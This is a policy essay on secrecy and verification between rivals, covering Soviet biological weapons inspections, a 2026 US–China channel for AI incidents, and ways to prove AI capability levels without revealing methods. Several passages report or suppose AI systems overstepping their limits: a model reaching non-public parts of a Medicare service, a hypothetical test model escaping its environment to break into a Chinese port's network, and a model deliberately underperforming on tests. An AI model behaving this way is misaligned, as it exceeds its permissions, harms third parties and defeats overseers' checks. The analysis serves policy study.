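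Soviet officials also had reasons to expand their biological weapons program. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the leadership, wanted money for genetic engineering, in which the country was far behind. Colleagues credited him with saying that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though the quotation may be apocryphal. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program, had to defend it against officers who thought it useless. An American program would have helped both men make their case. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the Americans had stopped, and Alibek came to believe that senior officials had used the fiction of an American program to create a sense of urgency.

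The disbelief was therefore probably real among the scientists, whom the KGB briefed on the supposed American threat, and much weaker at the top. Extreme compartmentalization helped preserve the disbelief, because the people who knew the truth had no need to tell those who built the weapons.

### How the visits broke down

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons program. American and British leaders and officials raised it with Gorbachev or his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev denied that the program existed, although Soviet documents show he knew of it. But he let a joint American and British team visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991.

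David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, describes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) how the hosts had used months of negotiation to clean up. At one institute, they closed the plague laboratories, claiming a quarantine. At another, technicians admitted to research on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the visitors found sealed equipment containing milling machines that the hosts said were for grinding salt.

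A Soviet team visited four American sites that December. Its members had studied satellite photographs of a round building at Fort Detrick that looked like a weapons test chamber, and they insisted on seeing it. The building held a pile of gray powder, which the Americans said was salt for icy roads. A Soviet colonel tasted it and confirmed that it was salt. At another site, an officer stopped the bus and climbed a structure to confirm that it was a water tower.

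Alibek was on that trip. He saw rusty doors, dusty tanks and two anthrax specialists at Fort Detrick, compared with two thousand in his own program, and became convinced that the Americans had stopped making weapons. The military members of the team were not convinced. Before they left, the head of Biopreparat had told a delegate to "come back with evidence that the Americans are making weapons", and the Soviet side then claimed that the United States had a mothballed capability. Alibek later moved to the United States and told American officials what he knew.

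In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed, and Russia signed an agreement with Britain and the United States on further visits. The agreement quickly ran into trouble. Each side could choose only four sites in a round, and Russian officials counted neighboring buildings as separate sites. When the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their old weapons programs, the Russians gave a much less detailed one in return.

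Russia also demanded visits to Western companies. The American drug company Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. The industry's anger over this contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention.

The talks died out by 1996, and the Russian military never opened its biological laboratories to visits. Kelly still credited the visits that did take place with confirming what Pasechnik had said, encouraging Yeltsin's admission and leading to the dismantling of some equipment. But they could not establish whether Russia had stopped its biological weapons work.

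### What separated success from failure

The table compares the main cases on three conditions that might explain the results.

| Step | Could the rival check? | Did both sides want to be seen? | Had relations improved first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Skies proposal, 1955 | Yes | No, only the United States | Somewhat |
| Fusion research, 1958 | Yes, by repeating experiments | Yes | Somewhat |
| Hotline, 1963 | Only partly | Yes, in a crisis | No, a crisis came first |
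| Satellites, from 1960 | Yes | No | No |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | No | No, mainly the United States | Yes |
| Stockholm rules, 1986 | Yes | Yes, over some officers' objections | Yes |
| Biological visits, 1991–94 | Partly | No | Yes |
| Open Skies treaty, 1992 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Better relations weren't enough, because both failures over biological weapons came during friendly periods. A country's willingness to be inspected mattered much more when the evidence was indoors than when satellites could see it. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same fermenters, so inspectors needed records, samples and honest answers, all of which the hosts controlled. Inspectors of AI data centers would face the same problem.

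The American experience after 1969 is more discouraging. The United States wanted the Soviets to believe that it had no biological weapons program, and it had told them the truth, except for the lies its spies spread. But it had to prove that there was no program anywhere in a large country, and no number of visits can quite do that. Soviet physicists had an easier task when they let the British measure their tokamak, because they only had to prove that something existed.

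### Did openness cause the thaw?

Skeptics argue that rivals open up because relations have already improved, and that the openness itself changes little. The Stockholm talks fit this view well. They began in January 1984 but made little progress until Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. *Verification* (Kokeyev and Androsov, 1990), a study by two Soviet diplomats, traces a dramatic change in Soviet policy on inspections after 1985.

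The measures also tended to fail when relations broke down. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021. In February 2022 Ukraine used the successor to the Stockholm rules to ask Russia about the troops near its border, and Russia did not answer. Hughes found little sign that the Cold War rules had persuaded anyone of the other side's good intentions. He attributes this partly to a focus on the adversary's capabilities rather than its intentions. One of NATO's stated aims in 1983 was to make it harder for Eastern countries to keep secrets, which is unlikely to have reassured them.

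Other evidence suggests that openness had some effect of its own. The superpowers set up the hotline after a near-disaster, while they were still rivals. Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, argues that such measures have helped to prevent fighting in South Asia and the Middle East without any political reconciliation. Benjamin Schaller found that Russian and Western arms control staff worked together fairly well even after relations between their governments broke down.

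The physicist Frank von Hippel makes the strongest claim for openness in an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025). He credits Evgeny Velikhov, Gorbachev's chief technical adviser on nuclear arms control, with helping to end the nuclear arms race by opening secret Soviet programs to foreigners. In July 1986, two months before the Stockholm agreement, American seismologists began taking measurements near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Three years later, American visitors inspected a laser center that the Pentagon had portrayed as a possible weapon and found its lasers far too weak to be one. Von Hippel took part in some of these projects, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the laser visit corrected a worst-case estimate.

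Velikhov could do this only because Gorbachev allowed it, which supports the skeptics, but the Pentagon could not have learned from Gorbachev's goodwill how weak the lasers were. Fisher (1998), in *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, concluded that nobody had clearly established whether the European measures changed perceptions, merely strengthened a change already under way, or were largely irrelevant. The second possibility fits the late 1980s best, but it fits the hotline poorly, because in 1963 the two governments needed only a shared fear of accidental war to agree on it.

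## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to tell each other about serious incidents involving AI. The two governments had barely talked about AI before. Like the Cold War hotline, the agreement would let one government explain an alarming event to the other, but it would not let the other inspect its labs.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no major agreements in the public record and described the talks as "setting up the table".

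President Biden and Xi Jinping were more specific when they met in Peru that November. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The promise required little of either country, because neither had announced a plan to hand that decision to a machine, and outsiders have no way to check whether they keep it.

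Official talks on AI then stopped. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called it remarkable that the leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks, given how fast the technology was moving. Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

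This time the governments left AI mainly to their trade negotiators. Researchers at Fudan University thought this was practical because the trade teams already met fairly often. On September 20, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI during trade talks in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Sing Tao reported that Bessent spoke afterward of an emergency hotline and of reaching a common view on dangers such as runaway AI agents. Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the incident channel in Washington later that week.

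### Two versions of the agreement

The two governments described the agreement in slightly different words. The table compares the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese version in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "artificial intelligence (AI)" |
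| The dialogue | The countries "established" it | They "agreed to establish" it |
| The next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |

The White House announced that both sides would use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese version doesn't use it. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. The difference could matter when an official decides whether to report an incident. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, is not a superintelligence, so an official who reads the American text literally could leave such a case out. More likely, the administration uses the term to mean AI.

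The two sides could also disagree about which meeting is due by November. Yonhap, which wrote the Korea Times story, took "by November" to mean the next meeting between Trump and Xi, while the Chinese promise of a "next round" sounds more like a session between officials. China's Foreign Ministry also announced that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The memorandum is a separate arrangement, but a serious AI incident might well involve both.

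### What happened in November

On November 10, Bessent said the leaders' upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, went further in its commentary on the agenda, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It called for the two countries to agree on what counts as a major risk and to set rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should follow if a government failed to report. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that the two sides had left specific questions for November because time was very short in September.

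Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed to human involvement in military uses of AI. He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions", then that they should take part in launching any "major military operation" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The second version is much narrower, because it would leave out most military uses of AI.

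Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to write AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), lists no agreement on AI and doesn't mention the incident channel. It says Xi urged the two countries to communicate more about AI's security risks and to keep AI under human control.

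The leaders discussed AI in November, but it is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange promised in the Chinese version. On November 24, a caption to an article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What the channel would need

The governments have to agree on what to report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on the threshold or on who would staff the channel. If the threshold is too low, officials will get too many reports of minor events, such as models filling in web forms, but if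 it is too high, they will hear nothing until there is a crisis. A rule based on effects would be easier to apply than one based on how advanced a model is. For example, each government could report any model that enters a computer system in the other country without permission.

The channel also needs someone on each side who can answer it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments. The people who know how to test AI models often lack the power to make decisions, and the officials who have that power can't judge the models. In Washington, at least nine offices are involved in the subject. A duty officer would need to understand a server log and be able to wake a minister. Working hours in the two capitals barely overlap, so one side would usually be calling at night.

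The receiver then has to believe the warning, which is easier if it contains details the receiver can check. But every useful detail also gives something away. A government that reports an escaped model reveals that the model exists and roughly what it can do. The report may also expose a company to lawsuits, or reveal a software flaw that the government's own spies would like to keep using.

### A model that reaches a Chinese port

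In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model strayed into parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that weren't open to the public, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is a close American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack, but China would have more reason to suspect one in a similar incident. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina warns that other countries could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and a text from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy makes the same point about cyber incidents.

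Suppose an American lab is testing an internal model's hacking skills. The model finds a flaw in the test environment, gets onto the internet and breaks into the network of a company that runs a container port in eastern China. It copies some passwords and starts looking for other machines.

The lab first has to notice the incident, which took Anthropic months with some of its own incidents. Suppose this lab is quicker, shuts the model down within six hours and calls Washington. The law might not require it to report that fast. California's SB 53 generally gives a lab 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the report goes to the state rather than to Washington.

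If officials in Washington kept quiet in the hope that the port would never find out, Chinese investigators might still discover the intrusion themselves. They would see an American address, stolen passwords and a port that China's navy might need in a war over Taiwan. An American agency preparing an attack could leave the same traces, so any later explanation would sound like an excuse.

An early warning could be a short list of the times of the intrusion, the addresses the model used, the machines it reached and the passwords it copied. The port's engineers could compare it with their own records and lock the intruder out. They wouldn't need to know the model's name, its test scores or how the lab trained it.

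These details would also make the warning more believable, because an attacker would be much less willing to send information that lets the victim block the intrusion. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Chinese investigators start out thinking that an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect Washington to send a vague apology after 80 percent of accidents, but also after 40 percent of attacks, as a cover story. Such an apology would raise their estimate of an accident only from 50 to 67 percent (0.8/(0.8 + 0.4)). If they expect Washington to send a detailed warning after 80 percent of accidents but only 5 percent of attacks, that warning would raise the estimate to 94 percent (0.8/(0.8 + 0.05)). A clever attacker might still send the details, sacrificing one intrusion to protect others.

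The software flaws would be harder to discuss. If the model broke into the port through a flaw in a widely used program, China would need to know about the flaw to protect other networks, but could also use it against American companies before it was fixed. Washington might ask the program's maker to prepare a fix first, but that could take days, and the warning would lose much of its value.

Beijing would probably ask for more, starting with the transcript of the test. The transcript could show that nobody had told the model to attack a Chinese port, but it could also show how the model planned the break-in, so the lab would resist handing it over. Even without the transcript, Chinese planners would have learned that an American lab has an unreleased model that can break into a port by itself, which might frighten them more than an ordinary spying operation.

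The channel would work less well in the other direction. Chinese companies often release their models' weights, so a criminal in a third country could use a Chinese model to break into an American power company. The model's developer would have no record of the attack and no way to shut the model down. If Beijing truthfully said it knew nothing about the attack, Washington would have little reason to believe it.

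### Calls that nobody answered

Earlier US–China hotlines often failed during crises. On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island. The two countries had set up a hotline between their presidents three years earlier, but for hours American officials could not get senior Chinese officials to take their calls. China held the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days.

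Much the same thing happened on February 4, 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day, and China refused. Its defense ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

China has also cut contact on purpose, freezing top-level military talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan (BenarNews' *US, China rebuild military-to-military contacts, as Beijing warns about Taiwan*). Biden and Xi restored the talks in November 2023, and Biden told reporters afterward that "we'll take the call" if either leader had a concern, according to *Biden and Xi agree to restore military ties* (2023).

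One possible reason Chinese officials didn't answer is that an officer who picks up before the leadership has settled its position can get into trouble. Another is that some officials think hotlines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China's coast, and compare them to seat belts for a speeding driver. Neither reason applies strongly to a warning about an escaped model, since the caller is offering help and asking for nothing. But a government that uses silence to punish a rival might refuse even a useful call, especially during a quarrel over something else.

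Some calls have gone through. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. Milley assured him that none was coming. A channel is supposed to correct worst-case estimates like Beijing's, although outsiders can't tell how much the calls calmed anyone.

The closest precedent for the AI channel is a series of US–China talks on cybercrime. The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) announced the talks in September 2015, along with a hotline for cases in which one side was unhappy with the other's response to a request for help. The talks lapsed after 2017, as relations worsened. A written system for routine notices might last longer than a hotline, because nobody has to decide whether to pick up the phone. The United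 States and the Soviet Union opened permanently staffed centers in 1988 to exchange such notices about missiles.

### Whether to talk before a crisis

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in California, want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before a crisis. The unanswered calls support their case. If a government uses a line only in emergencies, every call is a political event, and the people at either end may be strangers who use the same words differently. Regular notices about small incidents would test the equipment and show each side what an ordinary accident looks like. The expert quoted by aisafetychina also suggests joint exercises based on an imagined incident. The first exercise could use a case like the port.

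Others want the dialogue to do more. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo wants the governments to define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled hacking and model theft. Brookings considers both proposals too ambitious for the next phase. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, suggests in EconoTimes that the two sides start by sharing non-sensitive technical information.

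Skeptics can object that a government that is behind could use talks to stall, promising another round while it catches up and asking for concessions each time. Giving the subject to trade negotiators makes it easier to exchange concessions for talks, and the Fudan researchers expected the dialogue to lean toward issues such as export controls. So far, though, Washington has not loosened its chip restrictions in return for talks. It tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators have the opposite suspicion, that Washington asked for talks because it fears losing the race.

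Talks can also reveal secrets, because officials who explain how they test a model disclose some of what Washington protects by classifying its hacking test. That is a good reason to keep some subjects out of the dialogue, but a weaker reason to oppose the incident channel, where messages can be limited to a few lines about one break-in.

### What the channel could change

The channel could weaken the fourth link of a secrecy spiral, the move toward worst-case estimates, by keeping an accident from looking like an attack. It might also help a little with the third link, because each side would learn something about the other's internal models from the reports. But the reports would cover only models that had escaped or misbehaved, so a rival would learn nothing from them about a secret project that ran smoothly.

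The channel would not change the other parts of the secrecy spiral. A president who believes that AI will decide who rules the world can report accidents promptly and still race to build it. Neither government would have to slow down, publish more research or let its scientists travel.

Secrecy could also weaken the channel. If the model that reached the port belonged to a compartmentalized military program, the American duty officer might never have heard of it. When Beijing asked, he would say in good faith that no American model was involved. If Chinese investigators later proved him wrong, they would have little reason to trust the next message.

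## Proving AI capability levels without revealing methods

Through the incident channel, Beijing would learn only about American models that had gone wrong. To correct each other's worst-case estimates, Washington and Beijing would each have to show how capable their best models are in general. An inspection would be more convincing than an announcement, but the rival might also learn from it how to copy a model or attack the building that holds it.

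### Why inspections are hard to accept

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off between transparency and security explains why states so seldom limit their weapons. An agreement could save both sides the cost of an arms race, and good inspections would make trust unnecessary. But inspectors looking for forbidden weapons at a base may also learn how to attack it or how weak its forces are.

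In their model, a deal must meet two conditions. Inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating isn't worthwhile. And anything else they learn must not be so useful that their government would rather exploit it than keep the deal.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the conditions can conflict. Suppose a secret weapons program costs 2 a year and has a 10 percent chance of succeeding each year, and success is worth 100 more than getting caught. Cheating then gains 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8. If a cheat who is discovered would lose 20 in benefits from the deal, the chance of discovery must be at least 8/20, or 40 percent. A finished weapon would be discovered without inspections, so inspectors need to catch only a third of the unfinished programs (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4).

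Now suppose that inspections thorough enough to catch more than half would also tempt the inspecting side to attack. Then any catch rate between a third and a half would support a deal. But if the technology moves faster and the yearly chance of success is 15 percent, cheating gains 13 and inspectors have to catch about 59 percent. That is above the limit of one half, so no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several periods. They think Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors partly because he expected the United States to use what they learned to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of those years limited only large warships, which spies could count. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that rivals must be open to a deal before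 it matters how they would enforce one.

An AI data center would be difficult to inspect. Inspectors might want to know only how many chips it has and how capable its best model is, but the same building may hold the model weights, the training code and customers' data. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that inspectors could also learn about the hardware's vulnerabilities and the security systems. A state considering sabotage would also want to see the power supply.

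Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous at civilian companies in a country with a free press, where fewer military secrets are nearby and outsiders already know more. That describes the United States better than China. But a rival state wants a lab's trade secrets, so American companies would probably object to inspections as strongly as Pfizer did.

### Evaluators inside the labs

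Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab with nearly the same access as its employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators can also examine models that the public may never see.

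Leaders of several American labs promised such access in September 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work and would publish its risk assessments. Information about computing and training would stay private. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

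A published report can describe a capability level without revealing methods, as METR's finding on the speed of Anthropic's progress did. The evaluators would know much more than they publish, so foreign spies would have reason to recruit or hack them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that having evaluators work inside the lab at least allows tighter security controls on what they see.

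A lab could cheat by keeping its best model in a project the evaluators don't know about. It could also try to influence their report. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask labs to admit several organizations, give them full editorial control and never make payment depend on their findings.

These safeguards may satisfy the American public, but Beijing would have little reason to trust an American nonprofit working in an American company. GovAI also wants the evaluators to start with how labs monitor their AI agents, what the agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intend. None of this directly measures how strong a country's AI is.

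Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. They could test capability claims the same way. A rival would learn much more from a claim like "None of our models can break into a well-defended network unaided" than from a general safety report, and a mixed team with members from a country both sides trusted could check it.

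### Tests run on site

Rivals could also test each other's models without taking copies of them. The visitors would bring new problems, the host would run its model on them using its own computers, and the visitors would leave with only the scores. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024, but the two countries were allies.

A short test can be informative. If a model solves 30 of 40 new problems, the visitors can be fairly sure that it is better than a model that solves half of such problems on average, which would score that well only about once in 900 tries. Forty answers would be of little use for distillation. The problems may reveal more than the answers, since a hacking test can expose what the visitors know about software flaws. Bucknall and colleagues also point out that techniques for getting a model's best performance in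 a test can be used to improve a model. They cite early work on test environments that keep the questions private.

A country that hosts a test of its own AI can easily fake a low score by presenting an older model or telling a good one to make mistakes. Faking a high score is hard unless the country has seen the questions or has people secretly answering them. The test can therefore show that the country's AI is at least as good as its score, but a frightened rival wants to know that it is no better.

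### Counting chips

To show that it has nothing stronger than it claims, a government has to account for everything it could have built. It could start by declaring how many advanced chips it has and where they are, and let inspectors count some of them.

A data center with 70,000 Nvidia H100 chips can perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days if each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40 percent of that. No model trained there in that time can have used more. Inspectors wouldn't have to open every rack. If the operator had misreported one rack in ten, a random check of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of the misreported racks (1 − 0.9^30).

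Random checks don't help with sites that the government never declared. Bucknall and colleagues suggest spot checks on chip shipments as a backup, but those would miss smuggled chips. If the House committee is right about smuggling, China could not declare its chips honestly without admitting to it. Even a perfect count of chips would reveal nothing about algorithms.

Counting chips needs no new science, so governments could begin soon after agreeing to it. They would have to accept that rivals could use a list of data centers to choose targets, although satellites can already find the largest ones.

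### Records that prove a claim

A chip count doesn't show what the chips have been doing, but a lab could prove this with training records. During training, it would save copies of the model at regular intervals and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, a short number that reveals almost nothing about the file but changes if anyone alters the file. Later, the inspectors would pick an interval at random. A sealed computer that both sides had examined would repeat that stretch of training, compare the result with the next saved copy, and report only whether they matched.

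Such records could show how much computing went into a model. If they accounted for 1.8 × 10^26 of the 2 × 10^26 operations in the example above, at most a tenth of the site's capacity would be left for a secret project. They could also prove that the model in an on-site test came from the largest training run, which would stop the host from substituting an older one. The host could still instruct the right model to fail, unless the check also covered those instructions.

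If the sealed computer worked as promised, the inspectors would learn almost nothing about methods, but each government would worry about who had built it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival could hide a back door in a jointly developed system and use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the system in public and paying anyone who finds a flaw.

Cryptography might remove the need for a sealed computer. Of the proposals here, it protects methods best but is the furthest from use. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone confirm that a calculation is correct without seeing what went into it. But these proofs have required far more computing than the work they check, which is a serious obstacle when that work is the largest training run in the world. Bucknall and colleagues described methods for verifying computer use as early-stage, and said these methods would probably also have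 to resist physical tampering.

### Notice before large training runs

Governments could also notify each other before a lab starts a very large training run, giving the date and the approximate amount of computing. This would warn a rival months before a new model appeared. It would therefore shorten the observation lag, which affects whether rivals can slow down together.

There are domestic precedents. An American executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about planned training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union requires companies to notify its officials about models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

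A notice reveals no methods, but a would-be saboteur can learn from it when an attack would do the most damage. A government could cheat by saying nothing, or by splitting one training run into several that fall below the threshold. The threshold would also go out of date. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take only about 10^25 in two years. Still, notices need no inspectors or new technology, and a rival could compare them with satellite pictures and the models that later appeared.

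### Research that rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of technical safety research the United States and China could do together. They considered whether the work might make AI more capable in general, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm. The table summarizes four areas they examined.

| Area | Example | A main danger | Suitability |
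|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing a lab used | Hidden back doors | Better |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries bending standards to their advantage | Better |
| Infrastructure | A shared research computer | A rival using it to build stronger models | Worse |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of models | Sharing ways to get more out of a model | Worse |

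Verification research is a good candidate for sharing because it mostly confirms existing claims and so seldom makes a model more capable. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. A Cold War precedent is the American decision in the early 1960s to share basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

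These judgments rest on reasoning rather than measurement, and the study didn't compare how useful each kind of cooperation would be. That comparison might favor evaluations, since joint tests, unlike protocols, reveal capability levels. Bucknall and colleagues also say rivals shouldn't rule out the two harder areas. For example, a test of whether models produce false or biased content needs no military secrets.

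### Trading knowledge for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose a bargain that would deliberately reveal some methods. The leading state shares part of its AI knowledge, and in return the trailing state stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. They compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

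In the model, two states compete to reach a breakthrough that ends the race. Research costs money and can cause accidents that hurt both states. Each ordinary discovery is worth 1 per period, and the states split that value if both have the discovery. If the leader has five discoveries and the laggard has three of the same ones, the leader earns 3.5 per period (1.5 from the shared discoveries and 2 from the ones only it has) and the laggard earns 1.5.

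Under the pact, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so their levels become 6 and 4, and their earnings rise to 4 and 2. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard benefits from research without paying for it. If either breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

Simply paying the laggard to stay out of the race may not work. The leader's advantage would grow until the laggard could no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader could then stop paying. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race.

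When the breakthrough matters a great deal and ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable, the pact may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, it works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the other side prefers to try to overtake the leader, and if it is three or more, the leader sees too little threat to share anything.

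The pact can sometimes survive even if one side can't see whether the other is cheating. The laggard may decide that secret research isn't worthwhile if the breakthrough is far away or accidents are likely. If the leader's discoveries are hidden, the leader can share discoveries on a fixed schedule. But an unlucky leader may have nothing to share on a scheduled date, and the laggard can't tell whether the leader was unlucky or is cheating.

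The nuclear case gives the idea mixed support. Several states that could have built bombs insisted on access to civilian technology before accepting the treaty. However, some research finds that states receiving such help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. An AI pact would be harder to agree on. China would have to let the United States reach a possibly decisive technology first, and the United States, which accuses Chinese companies of stealing American methods, would have to hand some over.

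### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and says the text is open to new signatures. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI.

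The developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, which would reveal capability levels while keeping methods secret. Their promise on outside testing is weaker because they will support independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company that already limits access could argue that it complies. The signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of evaluations in a standard format, but the text doesn't define what is sensitive.

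The Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, as does the Dutch version, but the Canadian version omits it.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk. It may make OpenAI and Anthropic a little more open, but it gives Washington and Beijing no new way to check each other's claims.

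### Showing a narrow lead

Even a perfect system of proof might make the race more dangerous if it revealed that the rivals were nearly equal. A leader who learned that the American lead was only six weeks might cancel safety tests to protect it, as some race models predict. Stafford and Trager's example supports this concern, since the laggard refuses the pact when it is too close to winning.

The force of this objection depends on what rivals already believe. Public estimates put Chinese models only months behind, so confirming a narrow lead might change little. Revealing a wide lead hidden in internal models might be a greater surprise, and it could persuade China that it could not win and should either negotiate or turn to sabotage.

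Governments could reduce the danger by reporting only whether any of their models had crossed a few agreed thresholds, instead of publishing scores. One threshold might be breaking into a well-defended network without human help. If two governments both reported crossing it, neither would learn who was ahead. If only one did, everyone would know which country led in that ability, but not by how many months.
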